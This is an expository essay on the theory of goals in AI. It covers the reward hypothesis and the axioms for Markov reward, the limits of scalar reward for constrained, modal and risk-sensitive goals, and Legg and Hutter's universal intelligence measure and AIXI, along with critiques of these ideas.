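Herbert Simon worked in both AI and economics. He helped create GPS, and in 1978 he won the Nobel prize in economics for research on decision-making in organizations. His best-known objection to the economists' agent was that real people can't do its calculations and settle for options that are good enough, but he did not object to its neutrality about ends. In *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), he called reason "wholly instrumental" and compared it to a gun for hire, which can serve good goals or bad ones. He argued that no accepted rule of inference leads from facts alone to a conclusion about what anyone ought to do, so practical reasoning has to start from a value that it didn't produce.

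Hume had held a similar view, but Simon had also helped build a program, GPS, that worked this way. GPS took its problem from a person and could not judge whether the problem was worth solving. This shows that a problem solver can be purely instrumental, but not that every possible reasoner must be. A Kantian would say that GPS lacks the part of reason that judges ends.

In *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientists Parkes and Wellman (2015) wrote that AI researchers aim to construct "a synthetic homo economicus", the perfectly rational agent of neoclassical economics, which they called mythical. They named this new species *machina economicus*. In an interview with Harvard's engineering school, Parkes said that AI researchers frame a question by asking what the objectives are, what should be optimized and what they know about the world.

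Wellman's earlier paper on the same approach, *The Economic Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, made the more modest claim that it is useful to model behaviour in terms of a "rationality abstraction". The difference matters for language models because their developers do not write out a utility function for them to maximize. Pihlakas and Kuriakose gave the models they tested a scoring rule in words, and the models often failed to act on it. To find which utility function, if any, fits a language model, researchers have to infer it from the model's choices, as economists do with people.

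## Reward as the universal form of a goal

A utility function can score a whole history in any way. Reinforcement learning uses a narrower format, in which the agent receives one number, the reward, at each step and its objective is the expected total. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that this format can express any goal. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, reports that the claim covers "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". If this reward hypothesis is false, some goals change when a designer writes them as rewards.

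### Expressing goals and producing intelligence

In the 2021 paper *Reward is enough*, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed a similar-sounding idea, that maximizing reward is enough to drive behaviour with most or all of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence. A squirrel that maximizes its food has to see, remember where it buried its nuts and deal with rivals, so a single reward may produce many abilities.

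The reward hypothesis concerns which goals a person can write as rewards, whereas the 2021 claim concerns which abilities an agent acquires by pursuing a reward. Either could be true without the other. A person might be able to write every goal as a reward even if no learning method could pursue most of those goals well. Conversely, an agent might become highly intelligent by maximizing food even if some other goal could not be written as a reward.

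The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and Sutton used the same definition in a discussion published by AIhub. Bowling and colleagues point out that if this definition and the reward hypothesis are both right, solving reinforcement learning also solves AI.

### A reward for every history

Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly what conditions a goal must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a preference between lotteries over histories. The goal is defined without reference to the environment, which only limits the lotteries an agent can obtain. One policy is better than another if, from some length onwards, it always leads to the preferred lottery over histories of that length. This rule covers goals with a deadline as well as goals that never end.

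Suppose the preference satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so that a utility function u represents it. The agent can then receive, at each step, the change in utility which that step brings about:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

The reward for each step is the change in utility that the step produces. Suppose a gardener wants a robot to mow the lawn and then water it. That history is worth 10 to the gardener, and all others are worth 0. A robot that mows first receives 0 for mowing and 10 for watering, while a robot that waters first receives 0 for both jobs. Utility starts at 0, so in both cases the rewards add up to the utility of the complete history.

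If rewards may depend on the whole history, the hypothesis follows from the four axioms alone. But calculating such rewards requires memory. Watering earns 10 or 0 depending on what came before, and a more complicated goal might require remembering the entire history to calculate the next reward. Most reinforcement learning methods instead use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

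### The fifth axiom

To guarantee a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues added a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It concerns two histories, A and B, and what happens to the preference between them when the same step t comes before both. In terms of utility, it requires that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

The earlier step may shrink the gap between A and B by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, but the factor must be the same for every pair of histories.

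The axiom can also be stated in terms of lotteries, without utilities. Suppose γ(t) is 1, and let t be a day of rain, A a day at the beach and B a day at home. In one coin toss, heads gives rain followed by the beach, and tails gives home. In another, heads gives rain followed by home, and tails gives the beach. Both tosses offer the same chances of rain, beach and home, and differ only in whether the rain comes before the beach or before home. The axiom requires indifference between them.

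A holidaymaker who values rain at −2, the beach at 10 and home at 4 meets this requirement. The first toss is worth (8 + 4)/2 = 6, and the second (2 + 10)/2 = 6. But if the beach is more enjoyable after rain, and so worth 13, the first toss rises to 7.5 while the second stays at 6. Choosing another γ for rain doesn't help, because home keeps its value after rain, which requires a factor of 1, while the beach would need 1.3.

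Bowling and colleagues proved that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward r and discount factor γ represent it through the equation

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The main step of the proof is short. Let B be the empty history, set its utility to 0, and define r(t) as the utility of the single step t. The fifth axiom then turns directly into the equation. Applying the equation again and again to a history of steps t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on gives

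r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …

This is the discounted return, except that the discount factor γ may vary from step to step. A constant γ below 1 gives the usual discounted return, a γ of 1 gives a plain sum of rewards, and a γ of 0 marks the end of an episode such as a game. Bowling and colleagues also formalized the theorem in Lean 4.

The holidaymaker who likes the beach better after rain can still have a Markov reward if the record of each day includes the previous day's weather. "Beach after rain" and "beach after sun" then count as different steps, which can have rewards of 13 and 10. Researchers call this enlarging the state, the description of the current situation that the policy and the reward may use. In the extreme case, the state contains the whole history, and the reward becomes r(t; h) again. Jack's circular preferences similarly stopped counting as intransitive once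 one outcome was split into two. How much the fifth axiom restricts goals therefore depends on how detailed the state is.

### Whose history counts

An agent that pursues its own goals has to be able to compute its reward from what it observes. The theorem also holds when the goals belong to a designer, but Bowling and colleagues then apply the axioms to the designer's history of observations instead of the agent's, and the designer sends the reward to the agent as a separate signal.

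The strawberry grower, for instance, may see in spring that the plants have died, while the robot can observe only the weight of its crate. A preference for living plants can satisfy the five axioms over what the grower sees, and the grower can then send the robot a matching reward. The robot could not compute that reward from the weight of the crate. The same observation and action might earn it 5 on one day and 0 on another, and nothing in its own record would explain the difference.

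### One language, morning and afternoon

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues started from the task rather than from axioms. They imagined a designer, Alice, who looks for a Markov reward that conveys a task to a learning agent, Bob. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. For each kind, the paper gives examples that no Markov reward can express.

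This failure can occur with only two states and two actions. Suppose a shop robot greets customers in English or French. Mornings and afternoons alternate whatever the robot does, and the owner wants it to use the same language in both. Always English (EE) and always French (FF) are acceptable, but English in the morning with French in the afternoon (EF) and the reverse (FE) are not.

Because the robot's choices don't affect what comes next, mornings have the same total discounted weight under every policy, which we can call m, and afternoons have the same weight n. The value V of a policy is m times its morning reward plus n times its afternoon reward. Adding up the two acceptable policies gives

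V(EE) + V(FF) = m[r(morning, E) + r(morning, F)] + n[r(afternoon, E) + r(afternoon, F)]

The sum V(EF) + V(FE) contains the same terms as V(EE) + V(FF), so the two sums are equal. If both acceptable policies, EE and FF, were worth more than both unacceptable ones, V(EE) + V(FF) would be larger. No Markov reward can therefore rank EE and FF above EF and FE.

For example, suppose the owner sets a reward of 3 for English and 1 for French in the morning, and 2 for English and 4 for French in the afternoon. Over one day without discounting, EE and FF both earn 5, but EF earns 7 and FE earns 3, so the attempt fails. The best the owner can do is make all four policies earn the same, which gives the robot no reason to choose one over another.

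Abel and colleagues used the opposite task, in which the agent must choose a different action in each state. They also mention an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Bowling and colleagues trace such cases to the fifth axiom, because the value of greeting someone in French in the afternoon depends on what the robot did in the morning. Their remedy is again to enlarge the state. If the robot's state includes the language of its last greeting, the owner can give a reward of 1 for each greeting in the same language.

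To estimate how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues generated small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no Markov reward. Sets were less likely to have one when their policies differed more from one another. Random sets are probably odder than the tasks people want done, so these results don't show how often a real designer would want a task that has no Markov reward.

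Abel and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm that designers can use to find a suitable reward for a task or establish that none exists. But the algorithm needs a complete description of the environment. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having a single reward that works in all of them.

### Keeping a way back

In another example from Abel and colleagues, the task specifies what the agent should do in a state it never reaches, but two policies that differ only in that state always earn the same reward. Bowling and colleagues reply that two policies which lead to the same histories are equally good, so nothing is missing from the reward. This is persuasive if only what happens matters, but people sometimes also care about what an agent would do in situations that never arise. For example, a theatre manager wants an usher who would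 open the emergency exits in a fire, even in a year without fires.

People also care about what an agent could do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to where it started, even if it never does. They call such tasks modal, after the philosophers' term for facts about what is possible or necessary.

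In a single known environment, a designer can list the states from which the agent cannot return and penalize it for entering them. If the environment changes, for example because somebody locks a door, the list may be wrong. Skalse and Abate proved that such a penalty always works for one environment, but that no single reward works for all of them unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. A defender of the reward hypothesis can again enlarge the state, this time with a reading that shows whether the way back is open, and reward the agent for keeping it open. That is a fair answer, but producing the reading is then most of the work.

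### Several goals and one number

Silver and his co-authors accept that an agent may have many concerns but hold that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of them. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues object that some ways of balancing goals are not weighted sums. Skalse and Abate proved that a Markov reward can rank policies in the same way as a goal with several parts only if that goal amounts to a fixed weighting of the parts. Their theorem parallels the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 result that, under similar assumptions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

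Skalse and Abate require the reward to reproduce the whole ranking of policies, because training rarely finds the best policy and a designer needs the others ranked correctly too. If only the best policy mattered, the requirement would be far easier to meet, since for any deterministic policy there is a Markov reward that makes it optimal.

Suppose a drone can make one delivery a day, to either an eastern or a western village, and its owner wants to maximize the expected number of deliveries to whichever village has the lower expected number. If the drone always flies to the same village, the other gets no deliveries. If it chooses by tossing a coin, each village's expected number is 0.5 a day, so the owner prefers the coin toss to either fixed route. But under any reward for deliveries, the value of the coin toss is the average of the values of the two fixed routes, so no such reward can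 rank it above both.

Memory helps less here than it did in the shop. The drone could remember yesterday's route and earn a reward for alternating, but that rewards an actual balance over several days. The owner's goal also applies to a single day, when one village will certainly get nothing, because the owner cares about each village's chance of a delivery as well as the delivery itself. This goal violates the independence axiom, so even a utility function over complete records of deliveries doesn't express it. The defender's remaining option is to count "a delivery after a fair draw" as a different outcome from "a delivery" and to reward the draw.

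Limits on risk raise a similar difficulty. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, describe an animal that has to gather food while keeping its risk within a survival budget. Suppose it gathers as much as it can subject to an expected risk of injury of at most 1 per cent a day, and has these options:

| Way to spend the day | Food | Risk of injury |
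|---|---|---|
| Forage in the open | 10 | 2% |
| Forage under cover | 4 | 1% |
| Stay in the burrow | 0 | 0% |

The animal prefers foraging under cover to foraging in the open, because the open exceeds its risk budget. If it instead tosses a coin each morning and stays in the burrow on tails, foraging in the open on heads yields 5 units of food at a 1 per cent risk, and foraging under cover on heads yields 2 units at 0.5 per cent. Both plans are within the budget, so the animal now prefers the open. Mixing each option with the same third option, staying in the burrow, has reversed the animal's preference, which violates the independence axiom.

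If a designer replaces the budget with a penalty on risk, no size of penalty makes the coin toss strictly best. At 5 units of food per percentage point of risk, the open is worth 10 − 10 = 0, the burrow 0 and cover −1. The agent is then indifferent between the open, the burrow and any mixture of the two, so it may forage in the open every day and exceed the budget. With a lower penalty it always prefers the open, and with a higher one it never leaves the burrow.

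Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained goals of this kind can fall outside their account of what a goal is. A defender can add that the budget is a strange thing to want. An animal that minds being injured has a reason to care about every percentage point of risk, including those below the limit, and if it does, it can weigh them against the other things it wants.

Vamplew and colleagues also raise strict priorities as an exception. A taxi that put avoiding crashes strictly ahead of saving time would accept no extra risk, however much time it saved. If its reward instead treats a crash as a loss of a million minutes, the taxi accepts an extra crash risk of one in ten million whenever this saves more than six seconds. Raising the penalty lowers the risks it accepts, but never to zero. Strict priorities violate the continuity axiom, and the defender's reply is stronger here than before,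 because few passengers would want a taxi that makes an hour's detour to avoid the slightest additional risk.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate rewards help an agent learn. An agent that receives one number for food and another for safety can learn about both and adapt almost at once when their relative importance changes, whereas an agent that has only seen the total has to learn again. This is a good reason to keep the numbers separate during training, but doing so doesn't enlarge the set of goals that can be expressed. The agent still needs a rule for choosing between more food and more safety, and if that rule satisfies the five axioms, a single reward can express it.

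Developers can still build agents with goals that Markov rewards cannot express. Skalse and Abate point to existing learning algorithms that handle strict priorities, constraints and some modal tasks directly.

### Risk and the running total

Many people would take a sure $900,000 over an even chance of $2,000,000, although the gamble pays more on average. Economists usually describe this caution with a utility function that flattens as money increases. If utility is the square root of the amount, the sure sum has a utility of about 949 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 707. This preference satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. "Reward Is Enough" lists risk aversion among the things that a single reward can represent.

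Skalse and Abate proved that a Markov reward can't, in general, represent the goal of maximizing the square root of another Markov reward's return. If two Markov rewards with a discount factor of at least 0.5 rank all conceivable histories in the same order, their returns differ only by a constant and a positive multiple. Taking the square root keeps the order but changes the returns in a different way. For example, a person's first $100 adds 10 to the square root and the next $100 adds only about 4.1, so the same gain has to earn different rewards depending on how much the person already has.

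Including a running total of the money earned so far in the state solves this problem, because the reward can then depend on that total. Silver and his co-authors are therefore right only about agents that keep such a total.

Other cautious goals penalize variation directly. Suppose an agent scores each option by its average payoff minus the payoff's variance, which is the average squared distance from that average. A certain payoff of 4 scores 4, and a certain payoff of 0 scores 0. A coin toss between 4 and 0 has an average of 2 and a variance of 4, so it scores −2. The agent ranks the toss below both of its possible results, which again breaks independence.

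Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent of this type that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. If it dislikes variance enough, its best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the failure of Markov reward to the fifth axiom and suggest enlarging the state. An agent that remembers the first number can have a reward that makes this policy optimal. But its ranking of the other policies still violates independence, so adding memory lets a reward express the best policy but not the whole goal. The loss may not matter much, since it is hard to defend preferring a sure 0 to a coin toss that never yields less than 0.

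*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the reward hypothesis as the third of three assumptions that the field takes for granted. It cites the choices Allais described as evidence that the independence axiom rules out risk-sensitive goals, but this claim is too broad. The axiom rules out the Allais choices and goals such as the variance penalty, but it allows a square-root utility and any other caution that works by giving outcomes different utilities.

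### Values without a common scale

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan raise a different objection to completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who discusses whether values such as justice and mercy have a common measure. Ordinary experiences, such as a walk on the beach and a breakfast, may lack one too. A reward function assigns each experience a number, which makes any two of them comparable.

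Being unable to rank two options is different from being indifferent between them. Suppose a town council can't decide between a new hospital wing and a concert hall. If the council is indifferent, a small improvement to the hospital wing, such as a better waiting room, should settle the matter. If the council still can't decide, it did not value the two projects equally. No single utility function can represent its preferences, because equal utilities for the original projects would make the improved wing better than the hall, and unequal utilities would have produced a decision at the start.

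One reply draws on Chang's own remark that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, but can be greater in length or mass. By deciding what a machine is for, a designer may also settle the respect in which to compare its options. The machine also has to act, just as a council that must build one of the two projects has to choose. But a forced choice doesn't show that the council has a ranking. A designer who assigns arbitrary numbers where no ranking exists gives the machine complete preferences, some of which nobody held before.

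Hamidi and Deacon extend the objection with an argument from evolution. They separate an organism's many instrumental goals, such as keeping its temperature and acidity within limits, from the terminal goal of persisting and replicating. Evolution doesn't rank the ways of achieving that terminal goal. Grass and grasshoppers persist in different niches, and neither is better. Hamidi and Deacon infer that completeness fails for living agents, and that no single reward can represent what they ultimately pursue.

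Evolution has produced both grass and grasshoppers, and no common ranking covers them. It doesn't follow that a grasshopper's own options, such as feeding here or hopping away, lack a complete order, because it never has to choose between being a grasshopper and being grass. Hamidi and Deacon also concede that having many drives is no problem in itself, because a fixed function can combine them into one number, and that the state can account for weights that vary with circumstances. Their argument about survival budgets, which concerns independence, is stronger.

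Hamidi and Deacon also ask where rewards come from. An engineer supplies them in AI, while many theories derive animals' rewards from bodily setpoints and attribute the setpoints to evolution. Hamidi and Deacon think that this only postpones the explanation, which they seek in the physics of systems that maintain and copy themselves. In their view, an agent with an engineer's reward has no standards of success of its own. Hans Jonas made a similar complaint about cybernetics. Their view is compatible with the reward hypothesis, which concerns whether a reward can express a goal, not whose goal it is.

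### What a reward of 7 means

Most of these disputes concern the match between a number and a preference. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe this match using the linguistic distinction between syntax, the form of expressions, and semantics, their meaning. They treat reward as syntax. A reward of 7 means nothing alone, and neither does a series of rewards such as 2, −1, 0 and 4. Once there is a rule for adding up rewards and comparing the totals, their meaning is a preference between policies.

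Two different reward functions can therefore express the same goal. One of Abel and Ho's examples is a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, for motivation, also aims to beat the previous day's time. Suppose the runner gets one point for each minute of improvement and loses nothing for slowing down. Someone who alternates between 240 and 239 minutes earns a point every other day forever without improving. If the runner also loses a point for each minute of slowing down, the cycle earns nothing, and the total equals the overall improvement. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding bonuses of this second kind, suitably adjusted for discounting, never changes which policy is best.

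Temporal logic is a common alternative to reward as a notation for goals. Its formulas describe sequences of events, such as "water the lawn at some point, but not before mowing it". *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives examples of goals that each notation can express and the other can't. Temporal logic can express some rankings of policies that no Markov reward can. But when the environment and policies are deterministic, a policy either satisfies a formula or doesn't, so a single formula can't rank three policies from best to worst, which a Markov reward can often do easily.

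Abel and Ho list about a dozen such notations, many of which can express more than Markov reward can. Markov reward is popular largely because it is convenient for dynamic programming, a family of methods that calculate the value of each state from the values of the states that follow it. A designer who chooses Markov reward for this reason also accepts the five axioms.

Those axioms constrain how an agent's preferences over mixtures and sequences fit together, but they place almost no limit on what the agent prefers. The converse of the theorem of Bowling and colleagues also holds, so any assignment of numbers to steps, with any discount factors from 0 to 1, defines a preference that satisfies all five axioms. The reverse preference also satisfies all five, including the fifth, which requires only indifference and so is unaffected by the reversal. The drone's owner, who wanted to give two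 villages an equal chance of a delivery, could not express that goal as a reward for deliveries, but an owner who wanted the eastern village never to receive anything could express that goal as a fixed penalty for each delivery there.

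## Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence for any goal

A designer who writes a reward gives an agent one goal. In 2007, Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter used rewards to define how good an agent is at achieving goals in general. Their paper, *Universal Intelligence*, began by surveying about 70 informal definitions of intelligence. Most of the psychologists' definitions described an individual dealing with its surroundings and mentioned some kind of success, which implies a goal. Robert Sternberg, for instance, defined intelligence as skill in achieving whatever a person wants, which might be good grades for one person and a career in basketball for another. Many definitions also stressed learning and adaptation, which an individual needs only if it meets situations it couldn't have foreseen.

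Legg and Hutter condensed these ideas by proposing that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". This definition does not specify which goals.

### Telling the agent its goal

To measure how well an agent achieves goals, a tester has to give it goals. Legg and Hutter rejected building the goal into the agent, because each agent could then have only one. Explaining the goal in words works only with agents that understand language, and works poorly even with dogs. They chose to convey the goal through reward, as people do when they train dogs.

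Legg and Hutter wrote that a reward-seeking agent always pursues reward, so "in a sense its goal is fixed". In a broader sense, its goal changes whenever someone changes what earns the reward. A dog that always wants treats may have to sit for them one day and fetch a ball the next. The goal is therefore part of the environment. A chess program that rewards winning and one that rewards losing count as two environments, even though the pieces move the same way in both.

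One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which the environment tosses two coins at each step and pays a dollar if the agent has guessed the number of heads. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins strongly favour heads, an intelligent agent will notice this from the results and start guessing two. Nobody has to tell it the rules, but this makes poor performance harder to interpret, because the agent may be unable to do the task or may not have worked out what the task is.

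### A weight for every environment

Legg and Hutter had to weigh early rewards against late ones before they could combine results from many environments into one number. A discount factor would do this, but someone would have to choose its value, and they wanted a definition with no adjustable parameters. So they admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then determines how its reward is spread over time, which makes the trade-off between sooner and later rewards part of the task.

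Legg and Hutter included every computable environment, meaning every one for which a program can calculate the probability of each observation and reward. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight in an average. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simpler environments, following Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this rule. People who are asked how the series 2, 4, 6, 8 continues answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, followed by 58.

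Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, written K. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it on some chosen computer, the reference machine. A trillion zeros have a low K because a short loop can print them. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have a K of about a trillion, because no program much shorter than the list itself will reproduce them. The K of an environment is the length of its shortest description, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An agent with policy π then has the score

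Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in it, and the sum covers all computable environments whose total reward stays within the cap. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every string. Legg and Hutter offered it as a definition of intelligence and left practical tests for later.

### Two environments with opposite rewards

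To illustrate the formula, suppose there are only two environments. Each lasts for 100 steps, and at each step the agent chooses act 1 or act 2 and observes only its reward. Environment A gives a reward of 0.01 for every act 1, and environment B gives 0.01 for every act 2. A has a K of 3 bits, so its weight is 1/8, or 0.125. B has a K of 4 bits, so its weight is 1/16, or 0.0625.

| Agent | Reward in A | Reward in B | Score |
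|---|---|---|---|
| Always act 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Always act 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.063 |
| Toss a coin at each step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.094 |
| Learn to get 90 per cent of the reward | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.169 |
| Learn to avoid 90 per cent of the reward | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.019 |

The agent that learns to get the reward beats both agents with fixed habits because it does whatever is rewarded. It would do equally well if A stood for curing a disease and B for spreading it.

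Legg and Hutter made similar comparisons between more realistic agents. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess, and the game takes many bits to describe. A simple program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, though it would play chess very badly. Planning raises the score further. In one environment, resting at the bottom of a playground slide gives a small reward at each step, while climbing gives none but leads to a much larger reward on the way down. An agent that looks only one step ahead stays at the bottom, while one that looks two steps ahead climbs.

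### AIXI

Legg and Hutter derived their score from an agent that Hutter had defined several years earlier and named AIXI. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis with a prior weight of 2^(−K). After each observation, it raises the weights of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the others. It then considers every possible course of future events and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

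In the toy case, such an agent tries act 1 first, because A has twice the weight of B. If act 1 yields a reward, the agent repeats it to the end. Otherwise, it switches to act 2 for good. It earns 1 in A and 0.99 in B, for a score of about 0.187. Only an agent that knew in advance which environment it was in could do better.

No agent has a higher score than AIXI over all computable environments, but nobody can build AIXI. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that it is not even limit computable, meaning that no program can keep revising its guess at AIXI's next action and always settle on the right one. They also proved that programs can do this for agents whose expected reward is arbitrarily close to AIXI's.

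Although AIXI has the highest average, another agent can also be better at a particular job. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, which would start knowing nothing about roads. Google's driving system would be much safer, although it would do worse than AIXI at tasks unrelated to driving.

### Goals that count for less

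Legg and Hutter's score gives more weight to goals that are simpler to describe, even though AIXI will pursue any computable reward. Suppose one environment rewards a household robot for pressing a button, another rewards it for keeping the residents content, and the program for the second is 20 bits longer. The second goal then has about a millionth of the weight of the first, so a robot that presses the button perfectly in the first environment and makes everyone miserable in the second loses almost none of its score.

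Occam's razor is a rule about which hypotheses are likely to be true, and a complicated goal isn't false. Legg and Hutter could reply that the agent doesn't know in advance what will earn a reward, so for the agent the goal is a hypothesis too. That is a reason to give more weight to goals that people are more likely to set, but those goals aren't necessarily the simplest. For example, more people want a contented household than a pressed button, even though a contented household is a more complicated goal.

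Opposite goals have similar weights. If rewards run from 0 to 1, replacing each reward r with 1 − r reverses the goal, and this adds only a few bits to the program in either direction. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built this symmetry into a practical test that uses a random bit to determine whether to reverse the rewards.

The score is less neutral towards agents that have goals of their own. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe a "twin sister" of AIXI that minimizes reward and gets the lowest possible score. The twin has to predict its environment as well as AIXI does, because avoiding every reward is as hard as collecting every one. The last agent in the table is a small version of the twin and scores far below a coin toss. A machine that ignored the reward and skillfully collected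 bottle tops would also score badly, except in environments that happened to reward collecting them.

By Sternberg's definition, the collector is intelligent because it gets what it wants. The formula instead measures success at goals that a tester sets. Legg and Hutter argue that intelligence without an objective would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. This argument does not apply to the twin and the collector, because they have objectives and anyone can observe what they achieve. A low score is therefore evidence of low intelligence only if the agent was trying to earn the reward.

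### The choice of reference machine

The value of K depends on the reference machine, just as the length of a set of instructions depends on the language. Switching machines changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. Legg and Hutter expected this number to be small for reasonable machines. But even a few bits matter, because each bit changes a weight by a factor of two.

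Suppose a different machine can describe environment A in 1 bit and B in 10 bits. "Always act 1" now scores 0.5, and the agent that learns to get 90 per cent of the reward scores 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.001), or about 0.45, so by this definition the agent that always acts 1 is more intelligent than the one that learns.

Leike and Hutter proved a much more general result. For any policy that a program can carry out, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it almost the highest possible score. Their proof uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives any reward after the first departure from it, an outcome they called hell. Suppose the policy is to do nothing, the machine gives the hell environment 99 per cent of the weight, and doing nothing has an expected reward of 0.3. Acting can bring a reward of at most 1, and only in the 1 per cent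 of cases where it does not lead to hell, so its expected reward is at most 0.01. AIXI therefore does nothing, and it never learns that acting would not lead to hell, because it would have to act to find out.

They concluded that the Legg–Hutter score is entirely subjective, but added that the machines in their proofs "should be considered unnatural". It is difficult to define a natural machine. One proposal is that the machine and some standard machine must be able to imitate each other with short programs. This may not rule out the biased machine in the 99 per cent example, which needs only about seven extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. For the standard machine to imitate the biased one, the program has to describe the favoured policy, but "do nothing" is a short description. The proposal also requires a choice of standard machine.

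The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had raised the problem in 2009, and Legg and Veness tested how serious it is in practice. They used random programs as environments, generating them in a language with eight basic symbols so that short programs came up more often. They tried most of their agents on 10,000 samples. In the longest trials, of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked as the researchers expected. Random action scored zero, an agent that only tracked the average reward of each action did a little better, three versions of a standard learning method came next, and a rough approximation of AIXI came first. Small changes to the machine made no real difference.

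The experiment shows that a simple machine, not chosen to favor a particular result, can give sensible rankings. Legg and Veness acknowledge that it is only one machine. The experiment also can't refute a proof that other machines give different rankings, so an agent's score still depends on the choice of machine. That choice also affects how much each goal counts. A machine that handles lists easily gives more weight to tasks involving lists, and Legg and Veness suggest that a machine resembling the real world could weight each problem by how often it arises there.

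### Which environments to take seriously

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object to the weights themselves. As economists who study decisions made with incomplete data, they recognize the Legg–Hutter score as a standard quantity in their field, expected welfare under a subjective probability distribution. But they know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely than complex ones. People disagree about what simplicity means, and the universe contains both elementary particles and complex things made of them, such as mammals and nations.

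Decision theorists also have criteria that need no probabilities. The maximin criterion judges an option by its worst result, and minimax regret judges it by the most it can fall short of the best option. In the toy case, "always act 1" has a worst result of 0 and a maximum regret of 1. The agent that learns to get 90 per cent of the reward has a worst result of 0.9 and a maximum regret of 0.1, so it does better on both criteria without any appeal to Occam's razor.

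These criteria no longer distinguish between agents when the list includes every computable environment. Some environments never give any reward, so every agent's worst result is 0. Others give reward only if the agent begins by entering a long password, and for every agent there is some password that it will almost certainly fail to enter. Every agent's maximum regret is therefore 1 or very close to 1. Treating all patterns of reward as equally likely doesn't help, because past rewards would then contain no information about future ones and learning would be useless. This is the idea behind the "no free lunch" theorem, which critics have used against the score. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply because their weights are unequal. So a definition of this kind has to favour some environments over others, though it need not favour the simplest.

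Dominitz and Manski think intelligence lies in choosing which possibilities to consider. An intelligent decision maker neither assumes things without good grounds nor ignores credible information. They admit that this replaces the vague term "intelligent" with "credible" and "realistic", which are also vague. They accept neutrality about goals, since "decision theory does not question preferences", even those that some people find unethical.

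*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, also puts more weight on the environments that people care about. It uses the score to arrange AI systems on a scale. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it places at about the level of a median person, comes first. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would outperform large groups of human experts, is much further along, and AIXI is at the end. The report doesn't calculate a score for any system and describes its use of the score as "not literal". The score lets it treat intelligence as a continuous quantity with a theoretical maximum, so it doesn't need exact thresholds for AGI and ASI.

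Their working description of superintelligence is narrower than the formula. It requires superhuman ability across "virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity". As an illustration, they say the system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They also suggest restricting the score to tasks of present and future human interest, or giving such tasks more weight. A strict restriction would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. Either change would make the score more informative about useful systems, but would also make the definition of intelligence depend on what people want. For example, a strict restriction would exclude skill at arranging sand in patterns that interest nobody, which the 2007 formula counts.

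### Rival definitions

Legg and Hutter's definition does not require an intelligent agent to make good use of limited time and computing power, although several definitions they surveyed do. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. For the same reason, they accept that an impossibly large table of ready-made answers would be intelligent if it performed well enough.

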